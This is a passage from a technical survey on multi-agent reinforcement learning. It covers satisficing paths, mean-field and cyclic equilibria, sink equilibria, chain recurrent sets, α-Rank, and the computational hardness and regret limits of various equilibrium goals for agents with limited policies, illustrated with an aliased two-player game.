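Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, use a stricter standard, under which an agent is satisfied if its policy is within ε of a best response. A satisficing path is a sequence of joint policies in which satisfied agents keep their policies, while unsatisfied agents may switch to any policy, even a worse one. Yongacoglu and colleagues ask whether such a path leads from every starting point to an ε-equilibrium.

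They prove that it does in every two-player stochastic game with unrestricted memoryless policies. If neither player is satisfied, both can jump straight to an equilibrium. If only one is satisfied, the other looks for a policy that leaves both unsatisfied, after which both can jump. If no such policy exists, the unsatisfied player can move gradually towards a best response and stop when it comes within ε. The other player is still satisfied at that point because payoffs are continuous.

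They also prove the result for symmetric games with any number of players and use it to build a learning algorithm. Each agent keeps its policy fixed for a long period and uses its own rewards to estimate how far that policy is from a best response. At the end of the period, satisfied agents keep their policies, and the others sometimes pick a new one at random from a finite grid. In symmetric games, the algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability, even though the agents never see one another's actions.

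*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) extends the existence result to all finite matrix games. The proof makes more and more players dissatisfied until the remaining moves lead to an equilibrium, so temporarily worse play can help learners escape a cycle. The paper leaves open stochastic games with three or more players, and agents with restricted policy spaces. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) shows that restrictions can matter, using a three-player game with exactly one equilibrium in deterministic policies. When two players are satisfied, the third can satisfy itself only by making one of them dissatisfied, so players who cannot randomize never reach the equilibrium from there.

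These results are about finding an equilibrium that exists. In the aliased game with ε = 0, satisficing learners would search forever. An ε-equilibrium exists only if ε is at least 0.207, the smallest possible value of the larger of the two players' gains. Suppose that ε = 0.21, Row always plays U and Column always plays L. Column is satisfied and Row is not. Row can switch to p = 0.3, which leaves Column 0.4 short of its best payoff and Row 0.3 short, so both may then jump to p = 1/2 and q ≈ 0.707, where both are satisfied. Random search would usually take a long time to get there, because at p = 1/2, q must lie between 0.70 and 0.71 or in the mirror-image range. The designer also has to know roughly how large ε must be.

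### Replying to an average crowd

With many opponents, an agent may be unable to keep track of them all. Economists often assume that it doesn't try. In the equilibrium studied by Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, each player has a state of its own, such as the quality of a firm's product, and treats the distribution of everyone else's states as fixed at its long-run average. Two conditions define the equilibrium:

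- Given this distribution, each player's policy is the best it can do, which is an ordinary single-agent problem.
- If everybody follows that policy, the long-run distribution of states is the one they assumed.

In a city with thousands of cafés, an owner would need to know only their own café's quality and the typical mix of competitors.

Adlakha and colleagues give conditions under which such an equilibrium exists and approximates the full game. As the number of players grows, what one player could gain by tracking the exact crowd goes to zero, if the other players' initial states are drawn from the equilibrium distribution. Random shocks must hit players independently, because a recession that hits every café at once would not average out.

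The approximation also requires that no player become dominant. In one of their examples, a firm of quality x earns revenue proportional to (x + 1)^θ, divided by the average of the same quantity over all firms. If θ is below 1, each further improvement adds less revenue, firms stop growing and the approximation works. With increasing returns, a few dominant firms may emerge, and ignoring what one of them does can substantially reduce another firm's profit.

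#### What each player sees of the crowd

*Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) studies games with finitely many similar players and considers different assumptions about what they observe. If every player sees its own state and the current distribution of all players' states, there is an exact equilibrium in memoryless policies that no player could improve on, even by using memory. Such an equilibrium may not exist when players see less. In one example, each player tries to guess the current distribution but sees only its own state. Its past states contain information about the distribution, so the best policy needs memory, and the game has no such equilibrium in memoryless policies.

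Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore also define a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's policy is nearly optimal according to its own value estimates. Each player forms these estimates by running Q-learning as if what it observes were the complete state. While everyone's policies stay fixed, the estimates converge under mild conditions, even if the player doesn't observe the complete state. The researchers prove that a subjective equilibrium exists if the players see either the crowd's distribution or the full state, but they have to assume it exists for more limited views.

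Each player in the aliased game faces a single opponent rather than a crowd, but could hold similar beliefs. Column always observes the same thing, so it would compare its average reward after L, which is pq/2, with its average reward after R, which is (1 − p)(1 − q)/2. Row would compare U and D in the same way. Both are content at the game's three first-order stationary profiles. At one of these, Row always plays D and Column always L. Column earns nothing there, but its estimates give it no reason to change because its rare experiments with R almost always begin or end with an L.

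## Cycles and recurrent sets as the outcome

Two players who take turns replying to each other in the aliased game cycle through its four corners forever. Some researchers treat a repeating pattern like this as the outcome of the game. The set of profiles that play keeps returning to can serve as a prediction of what learners will do, or as something a designer tries to improve.

### Cyclic equilibria

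*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) showed that algorithms can end up cycling even when a memoryless equilibrium exists and the players see everything. In its example, Player 1 decides in state 1 and Player 2 in state 2. Each can keep play in the current state or send it to the other, and the discount factor is 3/4.

| State and action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
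|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, send | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, keep | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, send | 0 | 0 |

When Player 1 always sends, Player 2's best reply is to send too, but Player 1 would then do better to keep. Player 2's best reply to that is to keep as well, which gives Player 1 a reason to go back to sending. In the only memoryless equilibrium, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

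Nash-Q and similar algorithms derive policies from tables of long-term action values. At this equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the player who is choosing. Tied values are compatible with any probabilities, so the tables can't be used to recover the 2/3 or the 5/12. If Player 2 also receives 0.25 whenever Player 1 keeps or Player 2 sends, every entry in both players' tables stays the same, but Player 1 sends with probability 1/2 in the new equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type, there is another with the same action values but a different equilibrium.

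They propose a different target. A cyclic policy is a finite list of memoryless policies that the players follow in rotation, using a shared clock. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any stage. Value iteration, which repeatedly works out the best actions when the game has one more step to run, finds a cycle of five policies in the example:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
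|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, in state 1 | send | keep | keep | keep | send |
| Player 2, in state 2 | keep | keep | keep | send | send |

Play soon settles into a cycle in which Player 2 keeps three times and then sends, and Player 1 immediately sends play back. Player 1 averages 1.8 per step and Player 2 averages 1.2, compared with about 1.21 and 1.13 in the memoryless equilibrium.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that, with a standard rule for selecting actions, value iteration finds a cyclic equilibrium in every game of this type and never converges to the memoryless equilibrium. In other games the guarantee is weaker. Values stay within fixed bounds, so they must eventually come close to values from an earlier step, and the policies in between form an approximate cyclic equilibrium. Nobody knew how long that would take or how long the cycle would be.

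In their tests on random turn-taking games, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 policies 99.99% of the time. When players moved simultaneously, it found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time, while in 26% of the largest games none of the methods tested found a memoryless one. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) reports that two other algorithms, which keep running totals of past regrets or rewards, did find the memoryless equilibrium in the original example. Garrido-Merchán still counts the theorem as one reason why dynamic programming, the basis of single-agent reinforcement learning, has no general counterpart in these games.

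*Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) gives a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic and which has no memoryless equilibrium, even approximately. By Fink's theorem, a game between unlimited agents with discounted rewards always has a memoryless equilibrium.

However, a shared clock does not give the aliased game a cyclic equilibrium. If Column plays L with probability a at the first step of some trip and b at the second, Row can limit Column's payoff on that trip to the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b), which is at most 1/4. But against any fixed schedule of Row's, Column can average at least 1/2 by either always playing L or always playing R, so in any pair of schedules at least one player can gain by switching.

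### Sink equilibria

The best-reply cycle is a sink equilibrium, though not an equilibrium. The concept comes from *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005). Its definition uses a graph with one node for each deterministic profile and an arrow wherever one player could move to a best reply. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set.

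Every finite game has at least one group of profiles that can all reach one another and from which no arrow leads out. If profiles that can reach one another are always placed in the same group, the arrows between groups cannot form a loop, because the groups on the loop would then be a single group. There are finitely many groups, so following the arrows from group to group must eventually lead to one with no exit.

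In the aliased game, the four corners form the only sink:

| Profile | Column's payoff per trip | Who moves next |
|---|---|---|
| (U, L) | 1 | Row, to D |
| (D, L) | 0 | Column, to R |
| (D, R) | 1 | Row, to U |
| (U, R) | 0 | Column, to L |

From any other starting point, play reaches the corners once Column has replied and then Row has.

Goemans and colleagues value a sink by its average payoff when each player is equally likely to get the next chance to move. Play then stays at each corner equally long on average, so Column earns 1/2. But this average depends on how quickly the players react. If Row takes m trips to react and Column takes n, Column averages m/(m + n), so Column earns 3/4 if it reacts three times as fast as Row. Gradient learners go round a similar circuit, but Column averages much less there because play stays longer where Column earns nothing.

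A graph of deterministic policies can mislead because it leaves out randomized ones. With the payoffs Bowling and Veloso printed, which Column pays, the four corners also form a cycle, and Column pays an average of 1/2. But the game has an equilibrium at p = q = 1/2, where Column pays only 1/4. The graph misses it because Column's best reply is to randomize. Such graphs are less likely to mislead when limited agents do best with deterministic policies.

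#### Good and bad sinks

A sink can be much worse than the equilibria of the same game. Goemans and colleagues construct a game with n agents, each of which has one responsible action and n irresponsible ones. Whichever actions the others choose, an agent's best reply is one of its irresponsible actions, so best-reply play leads to outcomes n times worse for the group than the best possible. The game's Nash equilibria are nearly optimal because, when the others randomize, an agent cannot tell which irresponsible action will benefit it, and the responsible action is usually better.

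In 2011, Robert Kleinberg and colleagues found a family of three-player games in which learners cycle through six strategy profiles and can earn arbitrarily more than in the Nash equilibrium (recounted in Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026, *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*).

### Chain recurrent sets

Sinks describe players who jump between deterministic policies. For learners that change their policies gradually, *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) uses chain recurrence, an idea Charles Conley published in 1978. A computer simulating the learners makes a tiny rounding error at every step. A profile is chain recurrent if someone choosing those errors could always make play return to it, however accurate the computer is.

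Points on a cycle and points where play stands still are chain recurrent, because play that starts there returns exactly to where it began. By Conley's theorem, play in any such system on a compact space approaches the chain recurrent set from every starting point. The set therefore always exists, and unlike a Nash equilibrium, it comes with a process that leads to it.

The chain recurrent set can be a very weak prediction of where play ends up. Papadimitriou and Piliouras use the replicator dynamic, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average. In matching pennies, every profile is then chain recurrent, because play keeps circling the centre and small nudges can move it from one circle to the next. In potential games, where a single function captures every player's incentives, the only chain recurrent profiles are those where play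 stands still.

Gradient play in the aliased game falls between these extremes. Without slips, it stops at (p, q) = (1, 0) or (0, 1). But at (1, 0), a slip that raises q above 0, however small, makes Column's slope positive, and play moves round to (0, 1). Another small slip sends it back. The chain recurrent set consists of this loop and the unstable centre.

### No dynamics reach equilibrium in every game

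Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that no learning rule of a very broad type can always avoid cycles when a game has an equilibrium. The result covers every rule that determines the next profile from the current one, does so continuously and without randomness, and never moves away from a Nash equilibrium.

Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. The proof runs as follows:

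1. If a rule always converged to the equilibria, there would be a continuous function V that equals zero on the loop and falls along every path outside it.
2. For any λ above zero, play that enters the region where V is at most λ stays there. When λ is large, this region is the whole space of profiles, which has no holes. When λ is small, it is a thin tube around the loop, which has a hole.
3. Both regions lead to the same final set, and Conley's theory says that all such regions must agree on a measure that counts holes. They don't, so no such rule exists.

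The example is unusual, since most games have a finite number of separate equilibria. For those games, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges by moving directly toward one chosen equilibrium. But someone must first compute that equilibrium, which can be as hard as the original problem.

Learning can also fail to converge when the goal is only an approximate equilibrium. Small changes to the example's payoffs give a family of games where this happens, provided that the learning rule leaves play unchanged at every approximate equilibrium. The preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) reports this failure for tolerances up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

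The theorem does not apply to random rules. Jumping to random profiles until one is nearly an equilibrium eventually works, but it can take exponentially long. Satisficing learners use a more selective version of this method.

### How well sinks predict learning

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) report in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* that a game's sinks can be found in time almost linear in the size of its payoff table. Sinks would therefore be very useful if they matched the attractors of learning, the smallest sets that draw in all play starting nearby. For this purpose, researchers use a graph with an arrow for every profitable switch, not just best replies.

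Every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink. Two-player zero-sum games have only one sink, and *Preference graphs* (2025) reports that it fully determines the attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou found games with two sinks but only one attractor, which disproved the conjecture that sinks and attractors match one to one in all games. Play can leave a sink when two players both gain by starting to move away from a profile, even though neither could profitably move all the way alone.

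In their 2026 paper, Biggar and Papadimitriou show that if a sink is a single cycle, it is always an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the size of the gains along it. For other cycles, they give a polynomial-time test of stability, and the answer is the same for the replicator dynamic and for players who reply to one another's average past play.

Outside such cases, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can*, construct a three-player game in which no player can profitably leave a certain set of profiles, but low-regret learners that start close to the set drift away from it. They also give a condition on the payoffs that rules this out.

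All these theorems assume that a player's payoff is linear in that player's own action probabilities, but Column's payoff is not. The aliased game has the same graph on its four corners as matching pennies, so the graph alone cannot distinguish it from a game where the average of the cycle is an equilibrium.

### Ranking policies by time spent

A game may have several sinks, and a designer may want to know which policies matter most. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, imagine a population of m individuals for each player, all using the same policy. Occasionally one individual tries another. If the new policy changes its payoff by d, it takes over the population with probability

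(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd)),

where α sets how strongly payoffs matter. With m = 50 and α = 1, a policy that gains 1 takes over 63% of the time, and one that loses 1 almost never does.

Harmful changes are rare but possible, so the process can reach every profile from every other. It therefore has exactly one long-run distribution, and α-Rank scores each profile by the share of time the process spends there. In the aliased game, each of the four corners scores 1/4 for every α, so they all tie. Column again averages 1/2.

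Omidshafiei and colleagues tested the method on versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero and on agents for poker and simulated football. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applied it to games that unfold over time, by treating each whole policy as a single choice. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but aliasing reduces it. In the aliased game, each player has two deterministic policies, which gives four profiles. If the players could tell the three states apart, each would have eight, which gives 64 profiles.

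### Prediction or advice?

A recurrent set describes what particular learning rules do, but it doesn't establish what an agent should do. Either player could exploit the best-reply cycle after noticing the pattern, so neither has a good reason to keep following it.

Tuyls and Parsons (2007) treated description as a large part of the purpose of studying multiagent learning. In *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, a reply to Shoham, Powers and Grenager in the same journal issue, they argued that real agents have limited knowledge and learn by trial and error, so a theory of how such agents adapt is more useful than one of perfectly rational play. They also doubted that the five aims could be kept separate, since a designer needs to predict a system's behaviour to improve it.

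One method finds where the replicator dynamic leads from each starting point. The share of starting points that lead to an outcome estimates how likely that outcome is. Weighting each outcome's payoff by its share gives an expected payoff for the whole game, which designers can use to compare different sets of rules. In one study of auctions, half the traders began with a strategy that imitates people and half with an automated one. All of them ended up using the automated strategy when the auction matched buyers and sellers at fixed times, and the strategy that imitates people when it matched them continuously.

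Tuyls and Parsons looked at outcomes where play comes to rest, but the same calculation works for cycles if we value each cycle at its average payoff. *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (2020) gives every policy in a sink the same score and proposes learning algorithms for finding better sinks. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) examines how likely play is to end in each sink from a given distribution of starting points.

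This makes recurrent sets most useful to someone who controls the rules of the game or all the learners in it. The designer of a single agent can also improve a cycle's average, for instance by making Column react faster. But Row's designer can make Row react faster too, and if both react on every trip, Column's average returns to 1/2.

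## Which goals can be computed or learned

In the aliased game, each player's policy is a single number, so a few lines of algebra are enough to find the best replies, the stationary profiles and the lottery equilibrium. In a larger game, a goal can exist but take too much computation or too many rounds of play to find.

### Measuring difficulty

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which roughly means that large inputs remain practical. Four harder classes matter here:

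- NP: yes-or-no questions where a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes.
- Σ₂ᵖ: questions of the form "is there an x that works for every y?", which seem to stay hard even for a machine that answers NP questions instantly.
- PPAD: searches for something that must exist because of a fixed-point theorem such as Brouwer's.
- CLS: searches for a point where gradual improvement, such as gradient descent, comes to a stop.

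A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Researchers believe that each of these four classes contains problems with no efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved it. CLS lies inside PPAD, so CLS-complete problems are probably easier than PPAD-complete ones.

Hardness results also depend on the precision required. At inverse-exponential precision, the permitted error can be as small as 2⁻ⁿ for a game of size n. At inverse-polynomial precision it shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/n², and at constant precision it doesn't shrink at all. Hardness at constant precision is the strongest result, because it means even a rough answer is hard to find.

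### A best reply can be hard to find

In one example, a single agent is in a building where corridors link some pairs of rooms. In each episode, the game picks a linked pair at random and takes the agent to one room and then the other. The agent paints each room red or blue and earns 1 if the two colours differ. It can see which room it is in but doesn't remember what it painted before.

With memory, the agent would always earn 1, but without memory it needs a fixed colour for each room. Randomizing within each room doesn't help, because the payoff is linear in each room's probability. With three rooms, all linked, the most the agent can earn is 2/3. With 100 rooms there are about 10³⁰ colourings, and choosing the best one is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. A lottery over colourings doesn't help either, because its average payoff can't exceed that of the best colouring in it.

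Deciding whether a single forgetful player can reach a target payoff is NP-complete in general (Tewolde and colleagues, 2024). It stays hard even if the answer may be wrong by any constant below one eighth of the payoff range. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that one information set is enough for NP-hardness if the player has many actions there. Carminati and colleagues prove hardness at constant precision even for players who always know how many moves they have made, so the hardness doesn't depend on losing track of time.

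A limited agent facing fixed opponents has this kind of one-player problem, so computing even a restricted best reply can be NP-hard. An unlimited agent would face an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved efficiently. Exploitability is also hard to compute for limited agents, because it depends on how much a best reply would gain. If a designer trains an opponent to exploit a policy and the opponent gains 0.1, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.1 but could be much larger.

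Finding a locally good policy is far easier. In the building, the agent can repaint one room at a time whenever that raises its payoff. Each change increases the number of pairs with different colours by at least one, so the process stops after at most as many changes as there are pairs. When it stops, at least half of the pairs have different colours.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

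A restricted equilibrium is a strategy profile where no player can gain from any available deviation, so asking whether one exists has the form "is there an x that works for every y?" Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that distinguishing games with an exact equilibrium from games without even an ε-equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete at inverse-exponential precision. The problem is already Σ₂ᵖ-hard at inverse-polynomial precision, even in two-player zero-sum games where no player faces the same decision twice.

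The proof combines the penalty shoot-out with another game in which it is hard to work out what the first player can guarantee. The second player first chooses either to stop, for a payoff of 0, or to continue to a coin toss that leads to the shoot-out or the hard game. The shoot-out has no equilibrium, so the combined game can have one only if the second player stops. Stopping is a best reply only if the first player can guarantee at least 0 in the hard game. Anyone who could decide whether the combined game has an equilibrium could therefore also decide whether the first player has that guarantee.

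Some games with forgetful players are still easier to solve. The same paper gives an algorithm that repeatedly divides up the strategy space and checks each part for an equilibrium. Its running time is exponential in the total number of actions across all the situations the players can tell apart, but polynomial in the size of the game if that total is fixed. In the aliased game the total is four, two for each player. So severe aliasing can make a game easier to analyse, while a game is much harder to analyse if an agent distinguishes thousands of situations but forgets how it reached them.

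### Finding a stationary profile

A first-order stationary profile is easy to check by testing each action at each information set. Finding one is harder. For a single forgetful agent, the problem is CLS-complete at inverse-exponential precision, but gradient descent solves it in polynomial time at inverse-polynomial precision. Tewolde and colleagues, who call these profiles causal equilibria, show that finding one is PPAD-complete with several agents. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary matrix game is also PPAD-complete.

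That hardness result uses games where the players' interests only partly conflict. Matrix games with two players and opposed interests are easy, so one might hope that zero-sum games between limited agents would be easier too. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, gave the first strong evidence against this. They study a minimizer and a maximizer of one smooth function that may be curved the wrong way for both. Their simplest example without a solution resembles the aliased game: the payoff is (x − y)², the maximizer runs to one end of the interval, and the minimizer follows. They prove that

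- deciding whether such a problem has a global solution is NP-hard, even approximately;
- a local solution always exists for small enough deviations, but finding one is PPAD-complete;
- an algorithm that can only evaluate the function and its slope may need exponentially many evaluations, whereas minimizing a function to a local solution takes a number proportional to 1/ε.

Their proof of PPAD-hardness needed coupled constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Limited agents normally have separate policy spaces, so the proof did not cover them. Their case stayed open until Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved, in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each variable can take any value from 0 to 1, regardless of the others.

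*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) then showed that finding a stationary profile to inverse-polynomial precision is hard even if the payoff contains only products of two different variables and each variable appears in at most three terms. The result covers zero-sum games between two teams whose members can't coordinate their deviations. Since a forgetful player is equivalent to such a team, the problem is also hard in zero-sum games between two forgetful players.

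Computation is easier when at least one player's payoff is concave in its own policy, because there are then algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε. The aliased game is one of these easier cases, since Row's payoff is linear in p.

When each player has one variable, the remaining difficulty is mostly in reaching extreme precision. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that this case is CLS-hard and that a deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, so making ε a hundred times smaller raises this minimum only tenfold.

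### Coarse correlated equilibria with and without a clock

Linear programming efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in a matrix game. One might expect the same in a stochastic game if the mediator also uses a memoryless rule, drawing a joint action from probabilities that depend only on the current state. Under discounting, equilibria with such a rule always exist when agents have full policy spaces, meaning they can play every memoryless policy.

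Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a memoryless coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard at constant precision, even with two players who take turns. The result is unconditional if the equilibrium conditions must hold from every state, but depends on an unproved conjecture if they need only hold on average over the starting states. Only one player acts in each state of a turn-taking game, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate and the problem reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) gives a simpler proof that finding approximate memoryless Nash equilibria in such games is PPAD-hard.

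*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) showed that computing these equilibria remains PPAD-complete even when a single player controls all transitions and the mediator's correlation makes a difference, so alternating control isn't the real cause of the hardness.

Efficient methods exist if the rule can change over time. A designer can work backwards from the last step, solving a small matrix game in each state and using the results as future payoffs for the step before. Under discounting, about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps are enough, or about 46 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang give an algorithm that learns such a rule in an unknown game, using a number of samples that grows linearly with the number of agents. The agents need a clock and a shared source of random numbers.

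Farina and colleagues point out that low-regret learning is efficient in single-controller games if agents can use a lottery over joint policies, in which a shared random draw before play assigns each agent a memoryless policy. This works because the controller's payoff is linear in how often the controller takes each action in each state.

It doesn't carry over directly to an aliased controller. In the aliased game, no single value of q gives the same visit frequencies as Column's lottery, so the frequencies an aliased controller can produce don't form a convex set. Working backwards from the last step also fails, because it assumes agents can choose separately in each state.

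### Regret depends on what the learner sees

Researchers usually study regret in games with K episodes of H steps each. If the learner sees the state and its own rewards but not its opponent's actions, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that its worst-case regret is at least of the order of

min(√(2ᴴK), K).

The proof uses something like a combination lock. The learner must make H correct choices in a row, and only the last step gives a reward. In each episode the opponent scrambles the intermediate states at random, so the learner can't tell whether it has made a mistake until the end. It has to search among 2ᴴ combinations, which for H = 30 is more than a billion.

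Seeing the opponent's actions isn't enough to guarantee low regret. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, consider an opponent that picks one of H memoryless policies at random before each episode. If the learner sees the actions but not which policy produced them, its regret over K episodes is at least on the order of min(K, 2ᴴ)/H. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, regret against the best memoryless policy can fall to the order of √K. But the computation is still hard, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent's short list of policies.

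These bounds are for learners with full policy spaces. Severe limitations can help because they leave fewer policies to compare. Standard bandit algorithms treat each of N policies as one option and have a total regret of roughly √(NK) over K trips. Column has only two deterministic policies in the aliased game, so after 10,000 trips its average regret per trip would be around 1% of the maximum payoff.

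#### Aiming for the equilibrium value

For zero-sum games, Tian and colleagues also study the easier goal of earning the equilibrium value on average. Without seeing the opponent's actions, their algorithm achieves regret of order K^(2/3) against this value. Two papers in 2026 improved on this result.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures regret against a stronger benchmark, which is the value the game would have if the opponent were restricted, in each state, to the action probabilities it has used there. Against a fixed opponent, regret measured this way equals external regret. If the opponent changes policy L times, the paper's algorithm has regret at most on the order of √(LK), and never worse than about K^(2/3).

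*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduces worst-case regret to √K and explains why earlier methods fell short of this rate. Suppose that in a million episodes, the opponent causes no loss until the last 10,000, then a loss of 1 in each. A running average of past losses never rises above 0.01, so the learner's estimates for those episodes add up to at most 100, while it actually loses 10,000.

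The new algorithm corrects for this lag by keeping up to (HK + 1)^S candidate tables of future losses for S states, H steps and K episodes. With three states, two steps and 1,000 episodes, that is up to about 8 billion tables, so the result concerns how much data is needed and does not provide a practical method. The paper describes external regret as settled when the opponent's actions are visible, but the lower bound by Liu, Wang and Jin applies to exactly that case.

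Aliased agents may be unable to meet this goal, because the equilibrium value is defined for players who see the state. An aliased Row can get less than that value no matter how it learns.

#### When everyone runs the same algorithm

Foster, Golowich and Kakade show in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that low regret is hard to achieve even in self-play, where no opponent scrambles states. Unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm can give every agent low regret in all two-player games if the agents use memoryless policies. With three players, the same is true for policies of any kind, under a slightly stronger assumption. Both results hold even if a central computer knows the whole game and controls all the agents. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number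 of players, regardless of computing power.

The comparison in these results includes policies that react to the history of play. An agent using such a policy can infer from earlier moves which joint policy the others are following and reply to it. Ensuring that no agent can gain in this way is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. If the comparison includes only memoryless policies, agents can learn efficiently in episodic games when they all use a suitable algorithm. D'Andrea and Light note that it is still an open question whether agents can learn efficiently during one continuous run with limited feedback.

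### The goals side by side

An asterisk marks results that assume full policy spaces.

| Goal | Does it exist? | Computation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted equilibrium | not always | Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether one exists | no general method |
| Memoryless equilibrium, discounted rewards | always* | PPAD-hard; efficient for two-player zero-sum games* | efficient in two-player zero-sum self-play* |
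| Equilibrium in lotteries | always | NP-hard with forgetful players | needs repeated best replies |
| Lowest exploitability | always | NP-hard even to measure | trained exploiters give a lower bound |
| Best reply to fixed opponents | always | NP-hard for forgetful agents; efficient* | local methods may stop early; efficient* |
| Low external regret against any opponent | yes, with lotteries | hard even if opponents reveal their policies* | can take exponentially many episodes*; feasible with few policies |
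| Equilibrium value on average (zero-sum) | yes* | efficient at K^(2/3), not yet at √K* | possible without seeing opponents' actions* |
| Memoryless coarse correlated equilibrium | always* | PPAD-hard, even with one controller* | no efficient method in general* |
| Time-varying coarse correlated equilibrium | always* | efficient* | efficient with shared randomness* |
| Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium | always* | value estimates and statewise regret* | proven rates* |
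| First-order stationary profile | always, if policy spaces are convex and payoffs smooth | PPAD-complete; CLS-complete for one agent | gradient play may circle or spiral away |
| Sink of best replies | always | nearly linear in the payoff table, which can be exponentially large | random-order best replies reach one |

Most of the efficient entries have an asterisk. For agents that cannot tell states apart, the general guarantees mostly concern existence.

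### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

Hardness proofs describe the worst games anyone can construct. Many of these games encode logic circuits, which a robot or a router is unlikely to meet, so the games met in practice may be easier. Poker programs are good evidence of this. According to Tewolde and colleagues, the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on simplified versions of the game in which players forget details, although such games are hard to solve in general. This evidence applies less well to a robot with a poor sensor, because the poker designers could choose what to forget so that little of value was lost, while the robot can't choose what its sensor misses.

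The evidence is less reassuring for best replies. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested Gurobi, a leading commercial optimizer, on decision problems for forgetful agents, drawn from applications such as privacy and the testing of AI systems in simulation. Gurobi found a policy it could prove optimal only on tiny instances. Regret matching reached first-order stationary policies on much larger ones, often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. In these problems, the local goal was therefore easier to reach than the global one in practice as well as in theory.

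Unstable training is weaker evidence, because a failure to converge can come from the learning rule alone. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, and also Bernasconi and Castiglioni, connect their results to the trouble engineers have in training pairs of competing neural networks. That may be right, but gradient play also spirals away from the centre of the aliased game, even though that centre can be found by hand.

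There are few theoretical results on how much data large systems need. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharp results exist only for relatively basic settings, and it concentrates on problems with finitely many states and actions and no function approximation. For neural-network agents, designers mostly have to rely on experiments. They can test directly whether small changes would improve a policy, but when they report its exploitability, they should also say how hard they searched for a better reply.

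## How the kind of limitation changes the choice

Bowling and Veloso also left open whether equilibria exist for the games and limitations that agents typically face in practice. A direct answer would require someone to count how often equilibria are missing from realistic games. Bowling and Veloso made no such count, and the largest recent comparison of game-playing networks used games in which theory guarantees an equilibrium. Theory and small examples do show which limitations put an equilibrium at risk, and so which goals suit which agents:

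| Limitation | Does an equilibrium survive? | Suitable goal | What a designer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policies | not where players need to mix | best response to steady opponents; a lottery against adaptive ones | whether one fixed policy beats every reply |
| Forced exploration, broken actuators | yes, under discounting | restricted equilibrium | how much the limitation costs |
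| State aliasing | depends on how payoffs curve | light smoothing if mild; low regret with a lottery if severe | whether committing beats mixing |
| Neural networks | no general answer | low exploitability | whether a retrained opponent gains |
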